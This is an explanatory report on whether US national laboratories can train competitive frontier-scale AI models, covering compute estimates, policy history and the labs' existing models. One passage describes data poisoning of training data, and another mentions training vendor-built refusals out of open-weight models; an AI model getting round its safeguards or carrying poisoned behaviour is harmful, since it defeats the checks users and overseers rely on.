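# Whether national laboratories can train competitive frontier-scale models

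## What would count as a competitive frontier-scale model?

Some of the US Department of Energy's (DOE) 17 national laboratories operate supercomputers that rank among the world's fastest for scientific work, but companies train all of the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2023, laboratory scientists, senators and two presidents have made various proposals for the laboratories to build large models too. Whether the laboratories could build a competitive one depends on what kind of model is proposed and which rivals it is meant to match.

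### The laboratories and their contractors

The federal government owns all 17 laboratories, but DOE itself runs and staffs only one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory (Anderson, the laboratory's director, in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*). At each of the other 16, a management and operating contractor, which may be a university, a company or a nonprofit, runs the laboratory for DOE and employs its staff. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Stanford University runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory, and the partnership UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which houses the Frontier supercomputer.

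The arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *2024 corporate overview* (2024), the government chose contracts so that it could control the production of fissionable material and still draw on scientists from universities and industry. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for the US Congress, points out that many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors' staff. Gallo adds that federal rules reserve such centres for research needs that neither the government nor private firms can meet as effectively, and forbid them to use their privileged access to compete with firms for federal research contracts. These rules do not stop a laboratory from training an AI model,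 but they put some pressure on it to explain which research needs companies' models do not meet.

Ten of the 17 laboratories, including Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge, belong to DOE's Office of Science, which pays for most of the department's basic research. They host accelerators, X-ray sources and other large instruments that outside researchers can use. The office had $8.24 billion for fiscal year 2024, including about $1 billion for its computing programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). The office grades its contractors each year. The grade affects their fee and can also extend their contracts.

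Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the nuclear weapons laboratories. They answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE that maintains the nuclear stockpile. The United States has observed a moratorium on explosive nuclear tests since 1992 (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, 2024), so these laboratories must assess ageing warheads by other means, including computer simulation, which is why they buy supercomputers. NNSA also has a much larger budget, and requested $32.8 billion for fiscal year 2027. Much of the weapons work is secret, and a model trained on secret data could not be released to the public. Other DOE offices oversee the remaining four laboratories.

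The laboratories vary widely in size. According to Gallo's figures, Sandia spent about $4.6 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, while Ames Laboratory in Iowa spent about $39 million. Only a few laboratories could attempt to train a very large model on their own machines. DOE's $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project placed its three exascale computers (machines that perform at least 10^18 operations a second) at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore.

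### How developers train a general model

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It processes text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the prediction error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers follow with post-training, which uses examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

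Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne who has organised much of the laboratories' AI planning, presented the same sequence in slides as a path from base model to "instruct" model to "aligned" model (Stevens, in *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*). Developers can also fine-tune an existing model by training it a little more on a small, specialised dataset. In distillation, they train one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

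Training computation follows a simple rule:

training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards from the error to find the corrections takes about four more. Stevens gives a fuller formula, 6N + 12LHQT operations per token. N is the number of parameters, and the second term covers attention, the mechanism by which the model relates each token to the others in its passage. L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each layer, Q the size of a head and T the length of the passage. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, 64 heads of size 128 and passages of 8,192 tokens, the attention term adds about 15 percent. People usually drop it for rough estimates.

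The word "active" accounts for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Pretraining such a model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for any one token, on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^24, FLOP. A computer with a peak speed of 10^18 operations a second would need about 35 days at that speed. Real runs achieve only a share of peak speed, called utilisation, and at 40 percent utilisation the job would take about 87 days. Trial runs, failed runs and post-training would need additional computing time.

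A frontier-scale model is a general-purpose model whose developers used computation within about a factor of ten of the largest training runs of its time. If the largest run of some year took 10^26 FLOP, a run of 10^25 would qualify, but the trillion-parameter example would not. The threshold rises as companies spend more. It measures only what went into a model, not how good the model is.

### Two kinds of "foundation model"

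Much of the confusion about the laboratories' ambitions comes from the phrase "foundation model". In the AI industry, it means a general model that people adapt to a wide range of tasks, and the leading ones have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Stevens's slides list OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, at about 1.8 trillion, a number OpenAI never published. Scientists at the laboratories also use the phrase for a model that they train on scientific data, such as molecular structures or climate records, and then reuse for many tasks in that field. These models typically have a few billion parameters. By the rule above, training a model with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, 1/2,500 of the compute in the trillion-parameter example. The same computer at the same utilisation would finish in 50 minutes.

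In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, a 2024 reply to a DOE request for public comment, Glenn Lockwood complained that DOE speakers switch from one meaning to the other. He described presentations in which they promise trillion-parameter foundation models for science on one slide and then, as proof that the approach works, cite papers about models with a few billion parameters, some of which train in a couple of hours. "The two have little overlap," he wrote, and he asked the department to say which it wanted.

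The complaint has merit because success with small models is weak evidence that a laboratory can train large ones. A team that trains a model in an afternoon has not had to keep thousands of processors working together for months, gather trillions of tokens of text, or run a long post-training programme. Lockwood estimated that training Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, would have occupied the whole Frontier supercomputer for at least three to six months.

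Lockwood has a stake in this question. He left a job at a DOE laboratory, partly because he thought the department's supercomputing was drifting away from the rest of the technology industry, and he has since worked in the AI infrastructure industry. He insists that the opinions are his own, but his industry would welcome his further advice that DOE leave trillion-parameter training to companies. Stevens's own presentation independently supports the point about vocabulary. One slide explaining foundation models includes both the GPT-4 figure and a line about early efforts at DOE laboratories to create foundation models for science. Stevens does not claim there that the two are similar in size, but a senator's aide could easily conclude that they are.

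Some projects have since blurred the distinction. Argonne's AuroraGPT, an effort to train language models for science, doesn't fit neatly into either group. Genesis-Science-1, which DOE and the company Arcee AI announced in 2026, is a trillion-parameter model for scientific use.

### From the 2023 proposal to the Genesis Mission

The laboratories had been holding workshops on AI since 2019, and Stevens counts more than 1,300 researchers who contributed. In the summer of 2023, laboratory staff published a 200-page report proposing six areas of work, including foundation models, AI control of complex machines, and fast "surrogate" models that imitate slow simulations. *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) reports that they conceded new foundation models for science and national security would take a "moonshot" level of effort. Stevens told Senate staff that the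 programme could be several times the size of the Exascale Computing Project, or more, and that only DOE and NNSA could carry it out with a strong focus on science, energy and national security. DOE itself had not yet taken a position, and Congress was considering a 5 percent cut to the Office of Science's computing programme.

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Department of Energy (DOE) to work with companies, universities and other agencies on foundation models for science, energy and national security. In 2024 the department proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a plan with four parts: data in a form that AI developers can use, computing infrastructure, trustworthy models, and applications. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to give DOE $12 billion for AI over five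 years, but Congress did not pass it.

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Darío Gil, the department's Under Secretary for Science, directs it. The planned platform would connect the laboratories' supercomputers and data, support robotic laboratories, and produce what ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported as "scientific foundation models". That phrase could cover a two-billion-parameter model of plasma or a trillion-parameter language model, so Lockwood's question to the department still applies under the new programme.

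On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but the order uses the existing definition of artificial intelligence in US law, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* likewise describes ordinary AI systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Usage remains mixed, and Giella found that half of the 12 Office of Science projects in one DOE announcement of "Super Intelligence" awards still had "AI" in their names. "Super Intelligence" in a DOE document from late 2026 therefore means AI in general and does not imply superhuman machines.

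### Three standards of "competitive"

The most demanding standard is to match the best company models across general work, such as programming, mathematics, writing and long tasks that a model carries out on its own. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, published in November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. To meet this standard, a laboratory would have to match whatever those companies were selling when its own model was ready, not when training began.

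A second standard is to match the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The leader is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that it trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed them by about six. A laboratory could therefore publish the strongest open-weight model in the United States and still fall short of this standard, though doing so might be worthwhile for a programme that exists partly to keep the country ahead.

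The third standard, leading on scientific tasks only, is the hardest to apply because so much depends on the task. For reading papers, writing code or planning experiments, the rivals are the same general models as before. Lockwood argues that a language model fine-tuned for one field does worse than a larger general model. If he is right, a laboratory that works only on scientific text must still meet the first standard. Other tasks involve data that look nothing like text, such as the surrogate models of plasma turbulence and of the oceans that the 2023 report recommended as pilot projects. A small model may well lead there, partly because few companies have tried. Almost any laboratory can claim to lead on a narrow enough task, so such a claim means little unless the laboratory names both the task and the rival.

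A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. If Argonne released a model tomorrow that matched Kimi K3.1 Pro in every respect, it would meet the open-weight standard but fall about three months short of the company standard. It would probably also lose to the companies' models on scientific tasks, unless its training had included something theirs lacked. A two-billion-parameter model that predicted plasma turbulence better than any other would lead on that task without being frontier-scale or general-purpose. A model trained with frontier-scale computation could still meet none of the standards if its data were poor or its post-training inadequate.

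A laboratory might reach the second or third standard at a small fraction of the cost by fine-tuning an open-weight model on its own data. But because another organisation would have done the pretraining, the result would be poor evidence that the laboratory could train such a model alone.

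## Why should a national laboratory build its own model?

Advocates of public training usually give some mixture of five reasons: science, security, independence from vendors, openness, and the wish for a public alternative to corporate AI. These goals require different models. A model with a few billion parameters would be enough for some purposes, and a company's model running on a government computer would be enough for others. Only a public alternative clearly requires pretraining at frontier scale.

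### Science without a market

Rick Stevens of Argonne and senior staff from five other laboratories made the scientific case in the Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023). They argued that companies follow market forces and often have very different data from the department's, so their goals only partly overlap with DOE's and leave out many of its central objectives. They also worried that commercial work was drawing researchers away from basic science. They wanted several campaigns, each with hundreds of people and about as large as the Exascale Computing Project, because they expected scattered small projects to bring only incremental progress.

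In 2024 DOE asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study foundation models. Their committee concluded in *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) that the department should develop its own models because private interests would not meet the government's needs. But it advised against competing directly in general-purpose models, where it estimated the leading companies' investments at between $10 billion and more than $75 billion each. Neither the laboratories nor the committee was disinterested. The laboratories would spend the money, DOE paid for the study, and the committee's chair had retired from Lawrence Livermore. The committee's advice against competing is more persuasive because a bigger programme would have suited its sponsor.

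Much of the science needs only small models. Stevens and the other organisers cited a surrogate for fusion simulations that runs more than 5,000 times faster than the code it imitates. The Academies' committee pointed to a weather model with 1.3 billion parameters that beat traditional forecasts while using less computing power. Companies also build scientific models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, another AI weather model. But the argument for a public builder holds up well for plasma turbulence, which has few buyers compared with weather forecasting.

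A critic of public AI provides some support for a national laboratory building its own model. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) grants that the US government has been a great innovator, but only where nobody could make money, as with the Moon landings and nuclear weapons. He meant this as an objection to public AI, which would enter a profitable industry, but the same reasoning supports public models of plasma, which offer little profit.

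Reading the scientific literature is a different kind of task, one that benefits from general ability. Stevens's group hoped that a language model could go through millions of documents, extract every recorded property of a material, and propose relationships that nobody had tested. Slides from a 2023 presentation to a DOE Office of Science advisory committee raised the possibility that "sufficiently powerful" foundation models could drive many of the uses in the laboratories' report. If so, scientists need a very strong model but perhaps not a specifically scientific one, and companies already sell the strongest general models. Google's AI co-scientist, which runs on the company's general Gemini model, has suggested new ways to slow liver fibrosis. The best reply to the scientific argument is therefore that laboratories should buy models for reading and planning, and build small ones when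 nobody sells what they need.

Some scientific uses require more access than a company's chat service provides. The Academies' committee wanted to connect language models directly to physics simulators during training. If a simulator can calculate how its output changes with each input, the training software can carry corrections back through both programs. An engineer could then ask why a vehicle has high drag, and the system would calculate which parts of the surface were responsible instead of drawing a likely explanation from old reports, as an ordinary language model would. Most DOE simulation codes lack the necessary interface, so the laboratories would have to rewrite parts of them. They would also need to adjust the language model's parameters, but they could do that with an open-weight model instead of pretraining their own.

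Another reason to build a model is to gain practice in training one. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* presents Stevens's project as a pilot for methods that scientists could use to pretrain and align their own general-purpose models. A modest model is the sensible place to start, even if the experience carries over only partly to a much larger run.

### Classified work

The weapons laboratories have uses for AI that few outsiders may see. When engineers find a fault in a weapon component, they spend months of staff time searching design, manufacturing and test records for the cause. The Department of Energy's 2023 report proposed language models that could process those records and help with the analysis. The security argument is that the government should control the data, training and weights (parameters) of any model used for such work.

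A laboratory can control a model's weights without pretraining the model itself. It can download an open-weight model, or license a company's model, and install it on a computer with no outside connection. Los Alamos already collaborates with OpenAI. Staff can then fine-tune the installed copy on secret records without sending them to anyone. The armed forces already depend on software that outsiders wrote. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the think tank CSIS, lists Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites that run on operating systems derived from Linux. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because engineers can read Linux's source code but cannot predict a model's behavior by reading its parameters.

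Advocates have a better argument when it comes to training data. Someone who slips material into a model's training data can make the model give wrong answers, an attack called data poisoning. A laboratory that adopts another developer's model can test for this, but it usually cannot inspect the data. The worry is greater when the leading open-weight model comes from China. Yet most of the problem would remain if the laboratory pretrained its own model at frontier scale, because it would need trillions of tokens, largely text written by strangers, and its staff could read only a small fraction of them. A smaller model trained only on records the staff had checked would give the government more control, but it would be less capable.

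Classified data poses a further problem, whoever trains the model. Clearance for one weapons programme does not entitle a person to see another's records, and a model trained on both sets of records might reveal one programme's secrets to people cleared only for the other. The National Academies committee considered federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the resulting parameter changes, but left open whether such methods can provably prevent leaks. The committee warned that some kinds of model may be incompatible with DOE's work if they cannot.

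### Independence from vendors

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argued that a government without its own models depends on a few firms and sometimes on a few individuals. Ganesh Sitaraman directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, and Alex Pascal worked on national security at the White House. They pointed out that a sole supplier can raise prices and demand concessions, and might withhold a product if its leaders disagree with government policy. They cited Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine as an example of such power.

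Lockwood did not believe that technology companies would behave this way. In October 2024, he asked when a major firm had ever withheld critical products over a political difference. He could not picture a successful company doing so, because the damage would outlast any one president.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 partly answered him. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of the company's Claude models, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) valued the disputed contract at up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to give way, and on 27 February Trump ordered the government to stop using its products. Most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months to phase them out,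 according to PBS.

The order also affected laboratories outside the dispute. Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, and at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson said DOE was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology (Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*).

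Two courts have since reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California found that the label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a separate designation under a different rule. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing security work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

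The dispute supports both sides of the argument. A major AI company did refuse the government's terms over a question of policy, which Lockwood had thought unlikely. But the president, not the company, cut agencies off from Claude, and a laboratory's own model would be no safer from a presidential order. A buyer with several suppliers also has a good deal of independence already, and the agencies found substitutes quickly. By the following Monday, the State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services had stopped using Claude, joining the Pentagon in moving to rivals such as OpenAI (Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026)).

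The government is not completely independent, since all the suppliers might insist on similar conditions. A copy of the weights on a government machine would help because the vendor could not alter it after delivery, although the vendor could have trained the model beforehand to refuse certain requests. With an open-weight model, the government could also try to train such refusals out. An April commentary in Fortune (2026) suggested government-led development and open-weight models for defence as separate responses to the dispute.

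A public model kept as insurance would only have to be good enough for work to continue, and open-weight models from other developers may already be that good. To hold down prices, a public model would have to come close to the best company models, because a vendor has little reason to charge less if its customers would never switch to the public model.

### Openness and reproducibility

Scientists need to repeat one another's work and find out what produced a result. A company can change or retire a model before anyone has repeated an experiment that used it. If the company also keeps its training data secret, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the model predicted a result or was trained on a report of it.

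Developers of DOE's simulation codes must check that a code solves its equations correctly, compare its results with experiments, and estimate how wrong those results could be. The National Academies committee found no equivalent methods for foundation models and warned that proprietary models and data can make such methods harder to develop. It suggested stricter requirements for higher-stakes uses. Exploratory research would need repeatable results that obey known physics. A model that informs a regulator's decision would need a full record of its data and training, and tested estimates of its uncertainty. One that controls critical equipment would also need tests on real hardware and a safe way to fail.

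Open weights are often enough for exploratory research. Anyone who keeps the weights and settings can run the same model again, although differences between processors may change some answers. Open weights are not enough for regulatory work, because they don't include a record of what went into the model. DOE could provide that record if it trained the model itself. Most models for regulatory work would have a narrow purpose, however, and full records are easier to keep for a small model than for one trained on trillions of tokens. Researchers who study abilities found only in the largest models are the main group that would need an open frontier-scale model.

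*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues on practical grounds against relying on companies' open weights. The largest models cost so much to train that companies may stop releasing them for free, and the weights are of little use to people without the computers and engineers to run them. A public institution can help those users without training a model. Argonne already runs a service that offers researchers open-weight models from Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as its own AuroraGPT, according to Business Wire. The possible end of free releases is more serious, because if American companies stopped publishing strong models, the laboratories would have to choose between Chinese models, ageing American ones and training their own.

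Openness also conflicts with the security argument, since a model trained on secret data has to stay secret. To serve both purposes, DOE would have to release an open model and then fine-tune a secret copy.

### A public alternative to corporate AI

The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes a more political argument, which has little to do with laboratories as such. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, a short essay of March 2024, he wrote that AI controlled by billionaires and corporations will tend to reflect their interests. He proposed that the federal government pay for foundation models and offer them as a public service, like roads and the post. Private models would continue, but companies would have to match the public ones on price, quality and ethical practice. The public would also gain a say in decisions such as whether to train on copyrighted works and who gets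 access when computing power runs short.

Sitaraman and Pascal went further, wanting the government to build data centres, train models on publicly owned machines, organise public data, and hire many more AI specialists. They also wanted to regulate private AI firms somewhat like public utilities, for example by keeping chip makers, cloud providers and model developers under separate ownership. They considered FASST, DOE's 2024 plan, a useful start but not ambitious enough. The president's budget had requested $455 million for it, and they expected it to rely partly on private infrastructure.

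Part of their case was that private firms invest too little in AI safety research, so public employees and independent researchers need the means to build and test frontier models. If a dangerous system appeared, they would want accountable officials in a classified facility to encounter it first, rather than company engineers with commercial motives.

Lockwood published irritated notes on their paper the following month. He thought its worst flaw was staffing, because the government cannot hire leading AI researchers just by offering more money. He complained that Sitaraman and Pascal had ignored decades of partnership between DOE's supercomputing programmes and industry. Much of the software behind AI is already open, including PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models, and government programmers are free to contribute to it. He argued that most of the money for public AI would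 go on duplicating what companies had built, leaving comparatively little for neglected public problems. He also asked what would happen to an expensive public data centre when Congress failed to pass a budget.

On safety, he replied that companies guard their most advanced work at least as closely as the government guards classified computing. He called competing with the largest AI companies to build models that researchers could inspect "not tractable, full stop." He said he would love to see a national laboratory train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running a few steps and writing a paper about it.

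Lockwood admits in the same piece that he is not an expert in AI or policy, and some of his points are little more than sarcasm. But later events support one of his objections. Sitaraman and Pascal claimed that public AI would be free from conflicts of interest and the whims of powerful private citizens, and Lockwood answered that people in public office also abuse power. In 2026 the California judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI use, so designers of a public model would have to consider how to protect it from the officials in charge.

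The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. In separate notes, Lockwood wrote "Ideally sure" about Schneier's proposal before calling it untenable in practice. He also accepted that the government has a special interest in AI for science and in making AI trustworthy, safe and secure.

Schneier's plan does require a competitive frontier-scale model. Companies would feel no pressure from a public service that was clearly worse than theirs, and the government would have to keep improving its model as they improved theirs. A national laboratory is an odd place for such a service, because the federal rules that Gallo described discourage it from doing work that private firms can do as well. Other designs exist. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes a later study, by Sitaraman and Karun Parek, of programmes in nine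 countries. They identified four common approaches, including a public option, outsourcing to private providers, and networks of collaborating institutions.

Safety research suits the laboratories better, particularly those that already handle nuclear weapons and classified information. Researchers who want to understand the most capable systems need to examine frontier-scale models, but they don't necessarily have to train them. Lockwood expected these models to remain proprietary and concluded that the government would have to work with the companies. Working with them would be enough if they let government researchers examine the weights and training records. If they offered only the access that paying customers get, the government would have a much stronger reason to train a frontier-scale model itself.

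## What have the laboratories trained so far?

National laboratories have pretrained several language models from scratch, all small by the standards of AI companies. Oak Ridge has released one with 22.4 billion parameters, and Argonne offers its researchers one with 7 billion. The trillion-parameter model that news reports credited to Oak Ridge was a speed test that stopped after ten training steps. Some of the most recent work on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer came from Intel, which makes the machine's processors, rather than from the laboratory.

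### The trillion-parameter test on Frontier

*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) examines how fast Oak Ridge's Frontier could train very large models and how best to divide a model that is too large for one graphics processor (GPU) among many. By the paper's count, training needs at least 14 bytes of memory per parameter: six to store the parameter at two levels of precision, four for its gradient (the correction that training calculates for it) and four for a running average of past corrections. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs at least 14 terabytes. Each Frontier GPU has 64 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least 219 GPUs, and more once they also store intermediate results.

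Developers usually combine three ways of dividing the work. One of these, tensor parallelism, splits the matrices inside each layer across several GPUs. Each GPU multiplies its own piece, and the GPUs then add their partial results together. They do this in every layer, so they need very fast connections. On Frontier, that means keeping each layer within one node, which holds eight GPUs.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into consecutive stages and runs each stage on different GPUs. The software divides each batch of text into micro-batches, and when a stage finishes one, it passes on the result and starts the next. Later stages sit idle at the start of a batch until work reaches them, and some stages sit idle again at the end. The ratio of idle time to working time is roughly the number of stages divided by the number of micro-batches, so using many micro-batches keeps idle time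 low.

Data parallelism copies the whole arrangement. Each copy processes different text, and the copies average their corrections before changing any parameters, so they stay identical. This is the easiest way to use more GPUs because the copies exchange data much less often. The drawback is that every extra copy makes the batch bigger unless each copy gets less text.

For the trillion-parameter model, the Oak Ridge team split each layer across 8 GPUs and divided the 128 layers into 64 pipeline stages of two layers each. One copy of the model therefore used 512 GPUs, and the largest test ran six copies on 3,072 GPUs. With 1,600 micro-batches per copy, the pipeline's idle time was about 4 percent of its working time.

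The team also had to adapt the training program, Megatron-DeepSpeed, because Nvidia and Microsoft had written it for Nvidia's GPUs and Frontier uses AMD's. The researchers converted the Nvidia-specific code, found ways around components that failed to compile on the AMD system, and worked with AMD to get versions of missing libraries. They then used an automatic search to try different settings on a 175-billion-parameter model, in jobs of up to 20 minutes. Many attempts ran out of memory, though fewer did as the search went on.

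Utilisation fell as the models grew, from 38.4 percent of peak speed for a 22-billion-parameter model to 36.1 percent for 175 billion parameters and 32.0 percent for a trillion. These are respectable figures for a machine designed for scientific simulation.

But the team trained the trillion-parameter model for only ten updates of its parameters. Ten batches of 1,600 passages come to about 33 million tokens, if each passage had 2,048 tokens, the length the paper uses when it discusses batch size. After ten updates, the parameters are still close to their random starting values, and the model can't write a sentence. The paper's example of a full run is 20 trillion tokens, which would take about 6 million updates, or about 20 years on the 3,072 GPUs at the measured speed.

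In *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, Lockwood complained about articles and headlines saying that the team had trained such a model. He cited the researchers' statement in the paper's introduction that they did not aim to train their models to completion. The journalists' mistake was understandable, since the paper has a section headed "Training a trillion parameter model" and uses the word "trained" for the ten iterations. Lockwood thought AI companies would learn little from the work because they already divided their models this way, but he called the demonstration very impactful because earlier ones on this scale had all used Nvidia GPUs. He acknowledged that he had relied on ChatGPT to help him understand the paper.

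The study leaves some doubt about whether the same method would work on the whole machine. The team reported perfect "weak scaling", meaning that three times as many GPUs did three times as much work. But each added copy of the model increased the batch by 1,600 passages, to a total of 9,600, or nearly 20 million tokens. The largest batch the researchers knew of for training an open model was 16 million tokens. Very large batches can stop a model from learning properly, and the team called this a major challenge in using a large part of Frontier to train one model.

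All 75,264 of Frontier's GPUs would hold 147 copies of the model. If the batch stayed at 16 million tokens, each copy would get about 54 passages for its 64 pipeline stages, too few to fill the pipeline even once. A real run on most of the machine would therefore have needed a different arrangement. The team also ran a harder test with the batch fixed at about 8,000 passages, and efficiency at 3,072 GPUs was 87 percent. But a ten-step test is too short to reveal the crashes and instabilities that can occur over several months.

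### Oak Ridge's released models

Some of the same researchers had already finished training smaller models. Yin, Dash and colleagues offer 13 FORGE models for download, six of them specialised in a single field such as biology or physics. The largest has 22.4 billion parameters, though the abstract of *FORGE*, their 2023 conference paper, gives 26 billion. It was trained on 257 billion tokens. According to the abstract, the text came from more than 200 million scientific articles.

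Oak Ridge's computing facility later turned the project into a speed test for OLCF-6, its next supercomputer project. In OLCF's *FORGE* benchmark description, 128 of Frontier's nodes process 261,000 tokens a second, so training on the full 257 billion tokens would take a little over 11 days. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that speed is about 18 percent utilisation. Dash and colleagues got 38 percent from a model of nearly the same size, possibly on fewer GPUs, so Oak Ridge's engineers seem to have become much better at using the GPUs efficiently.

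The FORGE models are usable but limited. In an example on the download page, a model continues the words "high entropy alloy applications include" with a string of loosely connected phrases, ending with "most widely used is steels". Oak Ridge had fine-tuned FORGE models for narrower jobs, such as sorting papers by subject, which suit them better than conversation does.

A second family, MatGPT, is smaller still. Yin, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier*, trained models of 1.7 and 6.7 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens about materials science. They cite an earlier finding that about 20 tokens per parameter is the best use of computation, and the larger MatGPT had only about two. Their aim was to compare two model designs under identical conditions and test whether a language model could help predict a material's band gap,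 a property of its electrons that is difficult to calculate, rather than to build an assistant. They combined MatGPT's numerical representation of a chemical formula with the output of another model that processed the material's structure. This improved the predictions, and the team reported the best results so far on a difficult materials benchmark. They also released the models.

Researchers have also used Frontier to adapt other developers' models. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) describes continued pretraining of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 184 of Frontier's nodes, and reports that the resulting model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in astronomy. That is a better reported result against a company's model than FORGE's or MatGPT's, but Meta had done most of the pretraining.

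### AuroraGPT

Early publicity about Argonne National Laboratory's AuroraGPT project also described a trillion-parameter model. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* reported in 2023 that the laboratory's scientists were already training a model of that size on 256 of the roughly 10,000 nodes in the new Aurora supercomputer. But the laboratory's *Project Overview* dates the start of AuroraGPT to March 2024. The project's plan for its computing time on Aurora was to build models of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more.

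Argonne funded the project through laboratory-directed research and development, an internal budget that a laboratory can spend on its own ideas. Eight groups handled planning, data, pretraining, evaluation, post-training, inference (running the finished models), distribution and communication. Venkat Vishwanath and Sam Foreman led the pretraining.

The data group had to prepare a large amount of text before any scientific training could start. In September 2025 slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, Rajeev Thakur listed about 100 million scientific papers as a target, along with several large public collections of web text. Many of the papers were PDFs, which are hard to turn into clean text. The accurate conversion programs are too slow to use on everything, so the group wrote software that estimates how hard each document is to convert and chooses a program accordingly.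 Another program finds duplicates, which waste computation and make a model more likely to memorise text.

Databases of proteins or chemical compounds were harder to use, because language models are trained on text. The group tried putting each record into a fixed template, but the sentences were so alike that a model would memorise them. The researchers then had another language model describe each record in prose, instructing it to stick to the facts and to write from a particular point of view, such as a virologist's or a geneticist's.

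It is unclear how much of this material went into the finished 7-billion-parameter model. The slides list Dolma, a public collection of general text, at 2 trillion tokens. The model was trained on the same number of tokens, so general text may well have supplied most of its training data.

The pretraining team had different problems. Aurora's Intel GPUs were new, and the usual training software had no built-in support for them. In slides from December 2025, Foreman called the work "incredibly difficult in practice" and mentioned poor network performance, a file system that other users could disrupt, and many unexpected failures as the number of processors grew. A simpler problem was that before each run, the software used a single processor to build an index of which passages went into which batch. This took about an hour for 2 trillion tokens, so anyone looking for a bug had to wait that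 long to see whether a change had worked. The team spread the job over many processors and cut the time to two minutes.

According to a case study by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, the developers took the design of Meta's Llama 3, changed the sizes of its inner layers to suit Aurora, dealt with instabilities in the first runs, and then trained the model on 2 trillion tokens. Training used 64 nodes and about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, calculated as 6 × (7 × 10^9 parameters) × (2 × 10^12 tokens). Meta had released a Llama 2 model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, in July 2023.

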